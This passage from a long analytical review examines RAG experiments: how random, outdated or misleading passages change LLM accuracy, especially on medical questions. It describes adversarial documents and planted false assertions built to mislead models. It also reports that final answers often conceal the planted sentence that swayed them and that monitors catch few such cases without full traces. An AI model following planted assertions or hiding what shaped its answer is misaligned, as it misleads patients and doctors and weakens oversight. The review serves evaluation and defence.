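Llama 3's 53-point gain with the original prompt came from malformed output. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores in place of the answer, and 98.5% of these counted as wrong.

Chat formatting removed that problem but made the 15-token limit much more damaging. The models now often began with a phrase like "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the limit before giving the answer. One question asked where the surname Mora comes from, and the passage called it Spanish, but the output ended partway through the document's title. Of Llama 3's wrong answers, 46.0% were cut off with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages. As a share of all outputs, cut-off wrong answers rose from about 15% to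 48%, enough to account for the entire 32-point fall in accuracy. Anyone who ran only this version of the test would have concluded that random passages do great harm.

Llama 2's score rose at the same step even though slightly more of its answers were cut off, so truncation doesn't explain the gain. The instruction to reply NO-RES is a better explanation. With the limit raised to 100 tokens, Llama 2 still gained 14 points from random passages, and with the gold passage alone, 51.7% of its wrong answers contained NO-RES. Some of these also contained a reasonable answer. Asked whom the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, one model wrote "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES. The passage gave that name as an alias of Emily D. West, but the answer key accepted only "Emily D. West".

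The gain disappeared with a new instruction that dropped both NO-RES and the five-token limit. With this instruction, 14 random passages lowered the scores of all five models by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 had not gained from random passages even with the original prompt. With another instruction, which let the models say they were unsure, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points, while the other four models lost 0.5 to 5 points.

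The new instruction isn't necessarily good for a real system. Every prompt in this test contained the answer, so a model couldn't lose points by never abstaining. Longer outputs are also more likely to include an accepted phrase, which may have raised all the scores in the last two rows.

Mazuryk and colleagues also conclude that compressing the models did not cause the effect. That holds for MPT, which improved at both levels of precision, but not for Llama 2. Without compression, Llama 2's score fell from 60.9% to 53.6% when they added 14 random passages. Another run of what appears to be the same test, in different software, gave 61.0%, so their rerun leaves some variation unexplained.

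### Did the rerun also test the harm?

Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiment with distracting passages only in the original settings. One such passage lowered Llama 2's score from 56.5% to 42.8%, and 18 lowered it to 37.9%, almost exactly as in 2024. They didn't repeat this test with chat formatting, longer outputs or newer models, so we don't know how much of the 19-point loss came from format. They also didn't rerun the realistic test behind the 35% figure with the new settings.

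The 2024 figures may overstate the harm, but the harm is probably real, since hard distractors also lowered newer models' scores in the study by Amiraz and colleagues.

Other tests give little reason to add random text. Lee and colleagues ran seven models on 11 tests, and adding a random document lowered 75 of the 77 scores and left the other two unchanged. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones and found no effect on one task but a large loss of accuracy on two others for most retrieval methods. The scores in these studies don't separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones, so some of the losses may come from formatting.

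### A medical model that stopped giving usable answers

Format problems can make retrieval look far more harmful than it is. In *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation* (2026), Rahat, Safowan and colleagues tested MMed-Llama-3-8B, a small model trained on medical text, on 500 yes/no/maybe questions from PubMedQA about the findings of medical studies. The model scored 27.0% without any passage, 68.8% with the gold passage, 42.6% with one retrieved passage, 20.8% with five and 17.6% with eight.

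The researchers describe the model as overwhelmed by noisy context. But they also report how many outputs their software could not read as yes, no or maybe, and this changes the picture:

accuracy = share of usable answers × accuracy among usable answers

| Prompt | Correct | Unusable | Correct among usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 27.0% | 26.2% | 36.6% |
| Gold passage | 68.8% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
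| Eight retrieved passages | 17.6% | 59.6% | 43.6% |

The score fell from 27.0% to 17.6%, mostly because the model failed more often to answer in the required format. If accuracy among usable answers had stayed at 36.6%, the rise in unusable answers alone would have cut the score to 14.8%, slightly below the actual result. There is therefore no sign in these figures that the model's medical judgment got worse.

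They don't show that its judgment improved either. The usable answers in the two conditions came from different sets of questions, and the model may have kept to the format more often on easy ones. Depending on how many of the unusable answers were correct, the true score could be anywhere from 17.6% to 77.2% with eight passages and from 27.0% to 53.2% without passages. These ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't show whether the eight passages helped or harmed.

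The gold passage is also an unfair standard for judging the search. Rahat and colleagues took the questions from one part of PubMedQA and the 61,249 searchable abstracts from another, so the search could find related studies but apparently not the study each question was about.

#### The 165 failures

To find out what went wrong, the team examined 165 questions that the model answered correctly with the gold passage but not with one retrieved passage. They sorted the causes as follows:

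| Retrieved passage | Share of the 165 |
|---|---|
| Distracting or ambiguous | 41.8% |
| Contradicted the correct answer | 37.6% |
| Irrelevant | 13.9% |
| Led to an unusable answer | 6.7% |

Some examples plausibly show topical search going wrong. One question was whether cytokines, a group of signaling proteins, can predict pancreatic disease when measured in pancreatic juice. The search returned a study of a different protein in blood, and the model answered no instead of yes. Another question was whether difficulty with everyday tasks predicts dementia one to two years later. The retrieved study compared people's current abilities without following them over time, and the model answered "maybe". The correct answer was yes, but "maybe" is a reasonable response to that passage.

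These 165 cases are measured against the model's answers with the gold passage, not its closed-book answers, so they are not harmful flips. The model got only 135 of the 500 questions right without passages, so at least 30 of the 165 are questions it got wrong without them. One retrieved passage raised its accuracy by 15.6 points over the closed-book score. The categories also don't explain the collapse with eight passages, because the cases come from the one-passage test, where few of the failures were unusable answers. A program assigned the categories, and no medical expert checked them.

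#### What the new prompt fixed

Rahat and colleagues then wrote a prompt that raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.0% with one passage and from 20.8% to 59.6% with five passages. In it, they warned the model that some evidence might be irrelevant or contradictory, gave three worked examples, and required the reply to be exactly one token (yes, no or maybe).

The researchers attribute the gain to better resistance to noise, but the new prompt also changed the required answer format, which could have produced much of the gain. They report only accuracy for the new prompt, which doesn't separate the two effects. They could have separated them by testing a prompt with the one-token rule and the examples but without the warning about bad evidence.

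They also adjusted the prompt in response to the model's errors, apparently on the same 500 questions, so it might do less well on new ones. The 59.6% score is not high either, because "yes" is the correct answer to about 55% of the questions in PubMedQA's labeled set, and always answering yes would do nearly as well. The new prompt is still worth using, since a doctor can't use a missing answer. But the team didn't test the prompt without passages, so we can't tell whether the five passages helped.

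### What a flip experiment has to control

The prompts with and without passages should differ only in the passages. An instruction to extract the answer from a document makes no sense when there is no document. It is better to ask the model for its best answer, in the same format each time, and to tell it that any passages may be irrelevant. Researchers who allow abstention should allow it in both conditions, though it may affect them differently.

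Unusable answers should be counted separately, just as abstentions should. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and passages never change which answer it chooses. If 5% of its closed-book outputs are unusable, it scores 570. If adding passages raises that share to 20%, regardless of the question, about 114 of those 570 correct answers are lost. The harmful flip rate appears to be 20%, although every flip comes from an unusable output. Excluding unusable answers would create the same selection problem as in the PubMedQA figures. It is better to prevent them by setting a generous output limit and accepting answers in varied formats. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option.

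The gold passage, if there is one, should be in the same position in every condition, or its position should vary in the same way across conditions. Random passages of similar length can control for prompt length, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, and a repeat run can control for answers that change by chance.

Researchers should write and adjust their prompts on one set of questions and count flips on another. Every new prompt also needs its own closed-book run, because a prompt that fixes the format may raise scores both with and without passages.

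## Does retrieval improve or worsen medical answers?

Retrieval can improve or worsen medical answers. It helps most when the library contains the answer and the model doesn't already know it. On exam questions that a model mostly gets right by itself, passages often lower the score by a few points. Nearly all the medical evidence measures only net changes in score, so it gives a minimum for the number of correct answers lost.

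### From search to answer

The most detailed evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. They had 18 medical experts make 80,502 judgments about how two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 questions. Half were questions patients had asked doctors online, and half were patient cases written as practice for the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question once without passages and once with 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts a complete answer needs. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly.

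The search was the first weak point. On average, 22% of the passages were relevant, with 28% for patients' questions and only 15% for exam cases, whose long histories make the search harder. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only a third of the must-have statements.

The experts then checked which passages the models cited. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 and 1.6. Just over 40% of the cited passages were relevant, compared with 22% for a random choice, but GPT-4o still left about half of the relevant passages uncited, and Llama left most of them. Llama also gave many references that were not among the passages, and the team could not confirm the existence of 77% of these.

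In the last stage, the experts compared the answers with and without passages.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Correct statements | down 1.6 points | down 1.9 points |
| Must-have statements covered | down 0.4 points | down 5.4 points |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 71.1% → 70.5% | 49.4% → 45.8% |

The last row covers the whole exam collection from which the team drew its 100 cases. The first row can fall much faster than the second because answers averaged about 20 statements, and one error was enough to fail an answer.

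Some errors are easy to trace to a passage. GPT-4o judged a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, to be normal without passages but abnormal with them, apparently because it had adopted an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned pages about a comic-book villain and a film of that name, and Llama described the villain. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly gave the length of the illness without passages, but gave the length of the flu season with them.

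### Did the passages cause the decline?

These examples don't show how much of the overall decline was due to the passages. GPT-4o's fully factual answers fell from 136 to 124, a net loss of 12. That loss is statistically significant by McNemar's test only if 30 or fewer answers changed in total, for example 21 for the worse and 9 for the better. More may well have changed, since both models' wording was partly random. The experts also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, with an agreement score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

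The exam results set a minimum for the harmful flip rate. Llama's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.8% with passages, so at least 7% of the answers it got right without them became wrong (3.6/49.4). For GPT-4o, the minimum is about 1%.

Kim and colleagues also found that Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage, but 85.5% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. The extra errors could come from harder questions rather than from the irrelevant passages. If a disease is rare, the library may have little about it, so the search returns passages about other diseases. The model may also have learned little about it in training, so it makes mistakes. Irrelevant passages and errors would then occur together even if the passages had no effect on the model's answers.

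A fairer comparison takes one set of must-have statements and measures how often a model's answers include them with and without passages, so that question difficulty is the same in both cases.

| Must-have statements | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No passage supported them | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |
| A passage supported them and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
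| A passage supported them but the model didn't cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |

The first row is the best evidence in the study that useless passages do harm. Llama left out many facts it had included when it answered from memory, while GPT-4o's loss was small. The figures measure completeness, so they mostly reflect missing facts, not false ones. The other two rows are harder to interpret because they sort the statements by how the model used the passages. A model that cites a passage in support of a fact has usually just stated that fact, so some of the gain in the second row, and some of the loss in the third, comes from the sorting.

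### Losses on exam questions

The team also ran the two models on up to 500 questions from each of five other medical exam collections. GPT-4o scored 86% or higher on three of them without passages, and its scores on those three fell with every number of passages tested. With eight passages, they fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points. Llama's results were mixed. With 16 passages, its score rose from 52.8% to 57.8% on MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, but fell from 67.2% to 66.0% on MedQA, which uses US licensing questions. With 500 questions, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

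Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open models from 2024 on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Yahoo Answers and a website where doctors answer patients. Each prompt with retrieval contained five passages. The abstract describes small and inconsistent improvements, typically within 1 to 2 points, which is a fair summary of the seven sets with open-ended answers but not of the three multiple-choice sets. The table gives average accuracy on those three.

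| Model | No passages | Best collection | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Of the 20 combinations of model and collection, 18 scored below the closed-book baseline, in which models answer without retrieval, and the other two beat it by half a point or less. The largest average loss was 7.1 points. On MedMCQA alone, Mistral's score fell from 72.6% to 61.3% with PubMed abstracts.

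The size of these losses is uncertain because the baseline prompt may have included a worked example that the retrieval prompt lacked. If so, part of the loss would come from the missing example rather than the passages. The printed baseline prompt contains only the question, and the printed retrieval prompt adds the passages and an instruction to use them. But in a separate test of worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.89% with one example, very close to its 82.8% baseline.

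The scores are also surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.8% on MedQA without passages, compared with 67.2% in the tests by Kim and colleagues. On MedMCQA the gap was 28 points. Lenient marking could explain this, and it would probably affect scores both with and without passages, because Llama's MedQA scores with passages were just as high. For Llama-3.1-70B, textbooks lowered the MedQA score from 89.1% to 81.1%, while Yahoo Answers raised it to 91.7%. Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be a better source than textbooks for licensing questions, so something other than medical content probably affected the scores. The 300-token output limit is one possible cause, because the prompt asked for detailed clinical answers and some may have been cut off before the model named its choice.

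The small gains on open-ended questions are also weak evidence of better medical answers. The main measure, ROUGE-L, scores how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score badly. The largest average gain was from 13.1 to 14.2 on a scale of 100. The exception was BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from PubMed papers. Llama-3.1-8B's score on it rose from 21.7 to 27.4 with PubMed abstracts in the prompt.

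### When the library has the answer

The belief that retrieval helps in medicine comes largely from MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, who reported accuracy gains of up to 18%. That was the best result among many combinations of models, search methods and document collections. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, which made far more errors that retrieval could correct than today's models do.

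Newer evidence that retrieval improves answers comes from questions about medical research. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, used about 8,500 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies on a treatment. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". Wang and Chen then tested two models with different texts in the prompt. In the PubMed condition, they excluded each question's source review, so the models had to rely on other papers.

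| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| One random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Top three PubMed abstracts | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| Abstract of the source review | 91.6% | 93.2% |

Ordinary search results raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by almost 20. A random abstract lowered each model's accuracy by 2 or 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

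The GPT-5 column needs caution because Wang and Chen extrapolated its results with added text from 500 questions that the model had first answered wrongly. Retesting only those questions can show which answers the added text corrects, but not which right answers it would spoil. GPT-5's score with a random abstract is below its baseline, so the extrapolation must have allowed for some losses, but Wang and Chen did not count them directly. Oddly, GPT-4o-mini beat the stronger GPT-5 with the same kind of search results. The study is good evidence that relevant abstracts correct many wrong answers, but weak evidence about how many right answers they spoil.

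The gains can be even larger when the correct answers come from the library being searched. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions written from the German guideline on mouth cancer. The models answered with and without five passages retrieved from that guideline, and the search found the right section for 92% of the questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged those that contained false or invented content.

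| Model | Accuracy | Answers with false content |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

The three weaker models gained the most in accuracy, and the gains of the two strongest were not statistically significant. False content fell substantially in all five. This is one of the more current comparisons, since the models date from 2025 and the team ran the paired tests in July 2026.

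However, the test favored retrieval. A third of the questions asked about the strength of a recommendation or the grade of its evidence, which few people could recall without the document. The prompt also asked for recommendation grades where possible, which encouraged models without the guideline to guess. The grading may also have been biased. Three surgeons rated the answers without being told which had used the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The AI grader's ratings may have had the same bias, since its accuracy was checked against the surgeons' ratings. This bias is unlikely to account for a drop in false content from 42% to 4%, but it could account for some of the smaller gains in accuracy.

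### Simple questions about HIV

Guidelines can also make answers slightly worse. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from 2025, excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV. The benchmark has 63 open-ended questions, from basic facts to complicated cases. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. With the excerpts, both models scored slightly lower on comprehension, reasoning and knowledge, and about the same on potential harm.

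One reason retrieval can worsen medical answers is that treatment guidelines leave out much of what doctors learn as students. When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, a model replied that the excerpts did not contain this information. The prompt had told it to say so and then answer from its own judgment, but it sometimes stopped without answering. In other cases, the models summarized the excerpts instead of answering the question.

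The team then removed the questions for which a model had said that the guidelines lacked the answer. With passages, Llama did better on the remaining patient cases but still did worse on the simple questions. MedGemma improved only on the shorter patient cases and did worse on both the simple questions and the most complex cases. The sample is small, with only eleven simple questions before any were removed, and the models' own replies determined which questions remained. But the result is plausible, because a model that already knows how HIV spreads can gain little from a guideline and can lose points by following an excerpt about something else.

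### Why the results differ

A model's closed-book score is only part of the explanation. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, gave the same models passages from the same medical library for four question sets. MedQA and MMLU contain exam questions, while PubMedQA and BioASQ contain questions about findings in research papers.

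| Questions | GPT-4o, no passages | GPT-4o, 5 | GPT-4o, 20 | Llama-3-70B, no passages | Llama-3-70B, 5 | Llama-3-70B, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.5% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 82.9% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| MMLU | 93.4% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 85.2% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| PubMedQA | 52.6% | 59.2% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| BioASQ | 87.9% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 82.9% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Llama-3-70B scored 82.9% on both MedQA and BioASQ without passages. With 20 passages, its score fell 3.5 points on MedQA and rose 6.4 points on BioASQ. Because the model and its starting score were the same, the difference must come from the questions and the material available in the library to answer them. With five passages on MedQA, Llama got wrong at least 11% of the questions it had answered correctly without them (9.3/82.9), and GPT-4o got wrong at least 6%.

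The library matters because it included PubMed, and PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts. When Ngo and colleagues replaced the library with summaries of 20 web pages found through Google, GPT-4o's score on PubMedQA rose only from 52.6% to 54.4%, and Llama's stayed at 59.2%. Retrieval seems to have helped on these questions mainly when the search could reach the right papers.

Exam questions differ because the answer to a patient case is rarely written down, so the student has to combine symptoms, test results and general knowledge. A passage about one of the symptoms can be accurate and still point to the wrong diagnosis. Exam questions are also so widely available that some may be in models' training data, as Ngo and colleagues point out. That would raise closed-book scores and make retrieval look worse than it would on new cases.

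These differences also explain why weaker models gained most from retrieval with the mouth cancer guideline but not in the study by Kim and colleagues. The search nearly always found the right section of the guideline, so models with more gaps in their knowledge had more to gain. In Kim and colleagues' study, the passages lacked two thirds of the needed facts, so the smaller model got little help and was worse at ignoring the rest of the text.

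### Is the search at fault, or the model?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the models' limited ability to use evidence, partly because all four search methods gave similar scores. But four methods that return mostly unhelpful passages would also give similar scores, so poor search results could still be the main problem. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure how the models used the evidence.

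The team also ran a more direct test on 100 PubMedQA questions for which an AI judge found that every search method had retrieved enough information to answer. With passages from BM25, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 41% without retrieval to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. When the team added 20 unrelated documents, all five models scored between 23% and 35% with every search method, which was lower than they had scored without retrieval.

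These scores are too low to take at face value. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. A model with 72 billion parameters should do better than that when the prompt contains the answer. It may have answered "maybe" too often or failed to give an answer that the software could read, as happened with the medical model that Rahat and colleagues tested on the same kind of question. The test shows that something went wrong when the prompt contained more text, but it doesn't show that the models misunderstood the evidence.

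Other experiments suggest that recent models use the right text well when they are given it. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both scored above 90% with the abstract of the source review. In the mouth cancer study, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 4.44 with search results to 4.96 when Vollmer and colleagues gave it the correct section, and its answers no longer contained false content. For models like these, finding the right passage seems to be a larger problem than using it. But these prompts contained only the right text, so the models did not have to pick it out from irrelevant passages, which GPT-4o did poorly in the study by Kim and colleagues.

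A system usually falls below its closed-book score only when the search returns passages that don't help and those passages change the model's answer. Models differ in how much such passages affect them, even when the search is the same. Given the same 16 passages, Llama left out more of the needed facts that no passage supported than GPT-4o did. Better search would have helped both models, so Kim and colleagues went on to test filters and rewritten queries. But Llama's larger loss came from how it handled passages that had little effect on GPT-4o.

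## What if a passage is wrong, outdated or about another drug?

A misleading passage, one that supports a wrong answer, usually lowers accuracy far more than an irrelevant one. In one test, a single web page with bad health advice cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 89% to 38%. But a model shouldn't ignore every passage that contradicts its answer, since the passage is sometimes right. Models often make mistakes because they misjudge what a passage is evidence for.

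### When is a change of mind justified?

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A and gives B the remaining 20%. It then reads a passage that supports B. How far its belief should move depends on r, the share of such passages that are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (1 − r) / r

The original odds for A are 80 to 20, or 4. If such passages are right 90% of the time, the new odds are 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44, or a probability of about 31%, so the model should switch to B. If they are right only 70% of the time, the new odds are 1.71, or about 63%, so the model should keep A with less confidence. When there are only two possible answers, the model should switch only if r, the reliability of the source, is higher than its original confidence, which is 80% here.

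A passage about another drug should leave the model's belief in A at 80%, because it would read the same whether the answer was A or B. A passage about a close chemical relative may offer some evidence, but much less than a 90% source. Often the model can't be certain whether a passage is about the right drug. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, in which case it is right 90% of the time, and that otherwise it favors A or B at random. The passage will then support B 70% of the time if B is true and 30% of the time if A is true. This makes it exactly as informative as the 70% source, so the model should keep A.

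Several passages can justify a change that one can't, provided they are independent. Two independent sources for B, each 70% reliable, would lower the belief in A to about 42%. If both describe the same trial, the second adds little, so the belief should stay near 63%. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims overweight repeated reports of one trial, and that recognizing the shared trial does not fully correct this.

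Independent studies can also mislead if most of the unfavorable ones go unpublished. Suppose a drug doesn't work, studies are right 80% of the time, and journals publish every positive study but only one in ten negative ones. About five of every seven published studies will then be positive. A reader who starts from even odds and ignores the missing studies will conclude from those seven that the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the drug, whereas allowing for the missing studies gives odds of about 29 to 1 against it. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) describes this effect in automated searches of medical papers and warns that the best-studied treatments are most at risk, because they accumulate about twice as much evidence as the others.

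### A bare assertion against made-up evidence

Models often change their answers for much weaker reasons than these. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, so at least about 47% of the originally correct answers became wrong (33.1/71.1).

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 questions from that benchmark to find out what kind of text does this. They added one sentence after the answer options, either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. The table shows how often each model then chose that option.

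| Model | Made-up evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

All three are reasoning models, and each followed the false assertion more often than the false evidence. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with false evidence and to 13% with a false assertion. One possible reason is that a model can check a clinical claim against what it knows but has nothing to check in an assertion. The assertion also points to the wrong option, so the models may partly be copying from the prompt. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test either explanation.

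The sentence's supposed source mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when it had no particular source, and only 4 points more often when it came from a patient. It makes sense to trust some sources more than others, but anyone can attach an authority's name to a false sentence, and patients are sometimes right.

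The team also added true sentences, and every model then chose the right option more than 88% of the time. That figure includes questions the models would have got right anyway. Still, some of the sentences corrected a model's mistakes, so training a model to distrust such sentences risks losing those corrections.

#### Can a reader tell that this has happened?

A doctor who sees only the final answer often can't tell that the model was given a false sentence. On 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. The reasoning traces, which a model writes before its answer, left it out in only 2–19% of cases. The final responses left out the false assertion in 73–93% of cases and the false evidence in 10–54%. Of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61–88% gave the wrong option it named.

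A misleading sentence can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it. The researchers took 40 such traces from the smallest model, all ending in the planted answer. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. With made-up evidence, the planted answer became the likely outcome about a third of the way through the trace. With a bare assertion, this happened almost three quarters of the way through. The evidence seems to affect the reasoning early, while the assertion acts close to the conclusion. But models may settle on any answer late, and the researchers didn't compare these traces with ordinary ones to rule this out.

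Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another language model look for answers that the added sentence had changed. It caught 78% of them, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, when given an open model's full trace and a description of what to look for. It caught at most 32% when given only the final responses. This is a practical problem because the leading companies withhold their models' full traces.

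These experiments put a single sentence next to the question, with no search step. A retrieved passage is longer, and its misleading sentence may be surrounded by accurate information, so the rates could be quite different in a RAG system.

### Web pages with bad health advice

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used whole documents, which is closer to real retrieval. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. Human assessors had already labeled web documents for each question as helpful or harmful, mainly by whether the advice agreed with medical consensus. The team also used adversarial documents, which other researchers had generated to mislead.

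Each prompt contained one document. The table gives accuracy on the general health questions, asked in neutral wording.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Most damaging adversarial kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
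| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

For GPT-4.1, the results with harmful documents imply a harmful flip rate of at least roughly 58% (51.2/88.9). The estimate is rough because questions with more documents count for more in the second figure. The study's margins of error are also too narrow because it treats the 175 harmful documents as independent, when they concern only 27 questions.

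Knowing the answer without retrieved documents gave surprisingly little protection against harmful ones. GPT-4.1 was 26 points ahead of DeepSeek without documents, but only 4 points ahead after both had read a harmful document.

Harmful documents misled the models less on COVID-19, where GPT-5 still scored 80.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models harder to resist misinformation about the pandemic. That is plausible, but the COVID-19 documents may instead have been less persuasive, since they came from news sites and the others came from the web at large.

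The wording of the question also changed the results. Some versions implied the right answer and others the wrong one, with phrases such as "My doctor told me that". Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions was 92.5% when the wording implied the right answer and 66.7% when it implied the wrong one. A helpful document raised these scores to 97.4% and 93.0%, nearly closing the gap. A harmful one lowered them to 50.9% and 32.6%. A bad search result is therefore most likely to mislead a patient who already believes a false claim.

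#### When good and bad documents appear together

Adding a helpful document to a misleading one repaired only part of the damage. GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% when given the most damaging type of adversarial document and a question whose wording leaned toward the correct answer. Adding a helpful document raised the score to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence minimizes the impact of bad evidence, but both scores are well below the 92.5% the model would have scored with no documents.

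The mix of helpful and damaging passages mattered more than their order. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when eight of ten passages were helpful, but it scored about 4% on the general health questions when eight were of the most damaging kind, even with favorable wording.

The team also let a reranker choose the ten passages. More than 90% of those it chose were adversarial, and accuracy on neutral general health questions fell to 13.0%. We can't infer from this how often a real search would fail, because more than three quarters of the documents in the collection were adversarial.

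### Contradictory and outdated abstracts

Most misleading passages in medicine are unintentional. Medical knowledge changes, and old papers stay in the database. In the 1990s, for example, many papers suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause, but a large trial in 2002 found that it did not. The older papers are still similar to questions about hormone therapy and heart disease, so similarity search will still return them.

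Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such papers in *When Evidence Contradicts*. They took the official Australian leaflets for 1,476 medicines and turned the headings into six questions per medicine, such as "Are there any side effects of abacavir?" The leaflets supplied the reference answers. They then searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and found at least one for 1,074 of the medicines.

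To detect contradictions, researchers paired similar sentences from different abstracts and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each pair conflicted. They scored each pair of abstracts by the highest probability among its sentence pairs. Five language models then answered questions using five abstracts, chosen as the most similar to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory.

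The main measure, ROUGE-1, compares an answer's wording with the reference. Javadi and colleagues state that contradictory abstracts lowered it by 18.2% on average, but in their results for the five models, it fell by only about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114.

Even that figure overstates the effect of contradiction. The average was 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts, so about three quarters of the drop appeared without much contradiction. Scores were higher with the most similar abstracts probably largely because those abstracts were more relevant. They were probably also newer, because the formula that selected them added a bonus for recent publication. The fairest comparison is between the least and the most contradictory abstracts, where the score fell by only 3.5%.

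Even the best model's wording score was only 0.163, and it is hard to say what these scores mean for a patient. The models also had to answer from the abstracts alone, with no closed-book run for comparison, so the study can't show how often the abstracts turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Javadi and colleagues also did not compare old passages with new ones, although outdated evidence was part of their question. They found that high contradiction scores are more common among papers published since about 2010, and suggest that newer research may overturn more old findings. But the scores could also rise if abstracts have grown longer, because a long abstract contains more sentences that might conflict with another abstract's. We still don't know how often an outdated passage makes a model abandon a correct, current answer.

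### Trials of toasters and heroin

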